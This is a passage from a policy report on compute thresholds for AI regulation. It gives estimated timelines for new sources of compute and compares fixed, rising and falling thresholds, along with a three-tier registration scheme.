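The dates below are rough judgements based on these growth rates. A development is "at the frontier" if it adds an owner, or a group of small holders, that could match the largest runs of the time.

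| Development | Matters for the reference run | Matters at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Neoclouds | Already, with several more by 2027 | CoreWeave now, few others before 2028 |
| Developers buying chips | 2026–2027 | 2026–2027 |
| TPUs sold to outsiders | Already | Mainly through Anthropic |
| State-backed projects outside the Gulf | 2027–2028 | Unlikely before 2030 |
| Chinese-made chips | 2027–2028 | 2030 or later |
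| Resale of old chips | 2028–2030 | Very unlikely |
| Training across small holders | 2028 at the earliest | 2031 or later |

### Raising, fixing or lowering the threshold

A law that takes effect in 2027 must specify whether and how its threshold changes afterwards. The table compares four policies that all start from 145,000 H100e at the end of 2025, assuming that the world's stock of AI compute triples each year and ownership shares stay the same. The falling threshold is based on an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year.

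| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Maximum owners above it, end of 2027 | Reference runs one exempt owner could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 145,000 | 145,000 | 280 | Less than 1 |
| Rises with the world's stock | 435,000 | 1.3 million | 37 | Up to 9 |
| Rises with frontier training | 725,000 | 3.6 million | 17 | Up to 25 |
| Falls as methods improve | 48,000 | 16,000 | 2,500 | About a tenth |

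Only the rising thresholds keep the list to a few dozen owners. They make sense if the danger comes from models more capable than any before, since only the newest and largest runs can produce those. Under them, however, an exempt company could by the end of 2027 carry out several runs that only a handful of companies could have managed in 2025.

A government worried about a particular capability, such as help with making biological weapons, needs a threshold that stays the same or falls. With such a threshold, it would soon be supervising hundreds or thousands of owners instead of a few dozen. If defences against that capability improved, the government would have a reason to let the threshold rise later.

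Under the three-tier design, a regulator could set a separate threshold for each aim, raising the one for full duties each year in line with the world's stock of AI chips and keeping the one for registration at 10,000 H100e. The registry would grow quickly, but it would show which companies were approaching the threshold for full duties. Tying increases to the stock rather than to the frontier is also more practical because chip sales are easier to estimate than the size of secret training runs.

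The registration threshold should fall only if small clusters prove able to work together. A training run of 10^25 operations across unrelated holders would be a good trigger for lowering it. That is about 20 times Covenant-72B's compute but only a fiftieth of the reference run's, so it would leave some time to act. If decentralised runs keep growing at their recent rate, somebody will complete a run that size in spring 2027.
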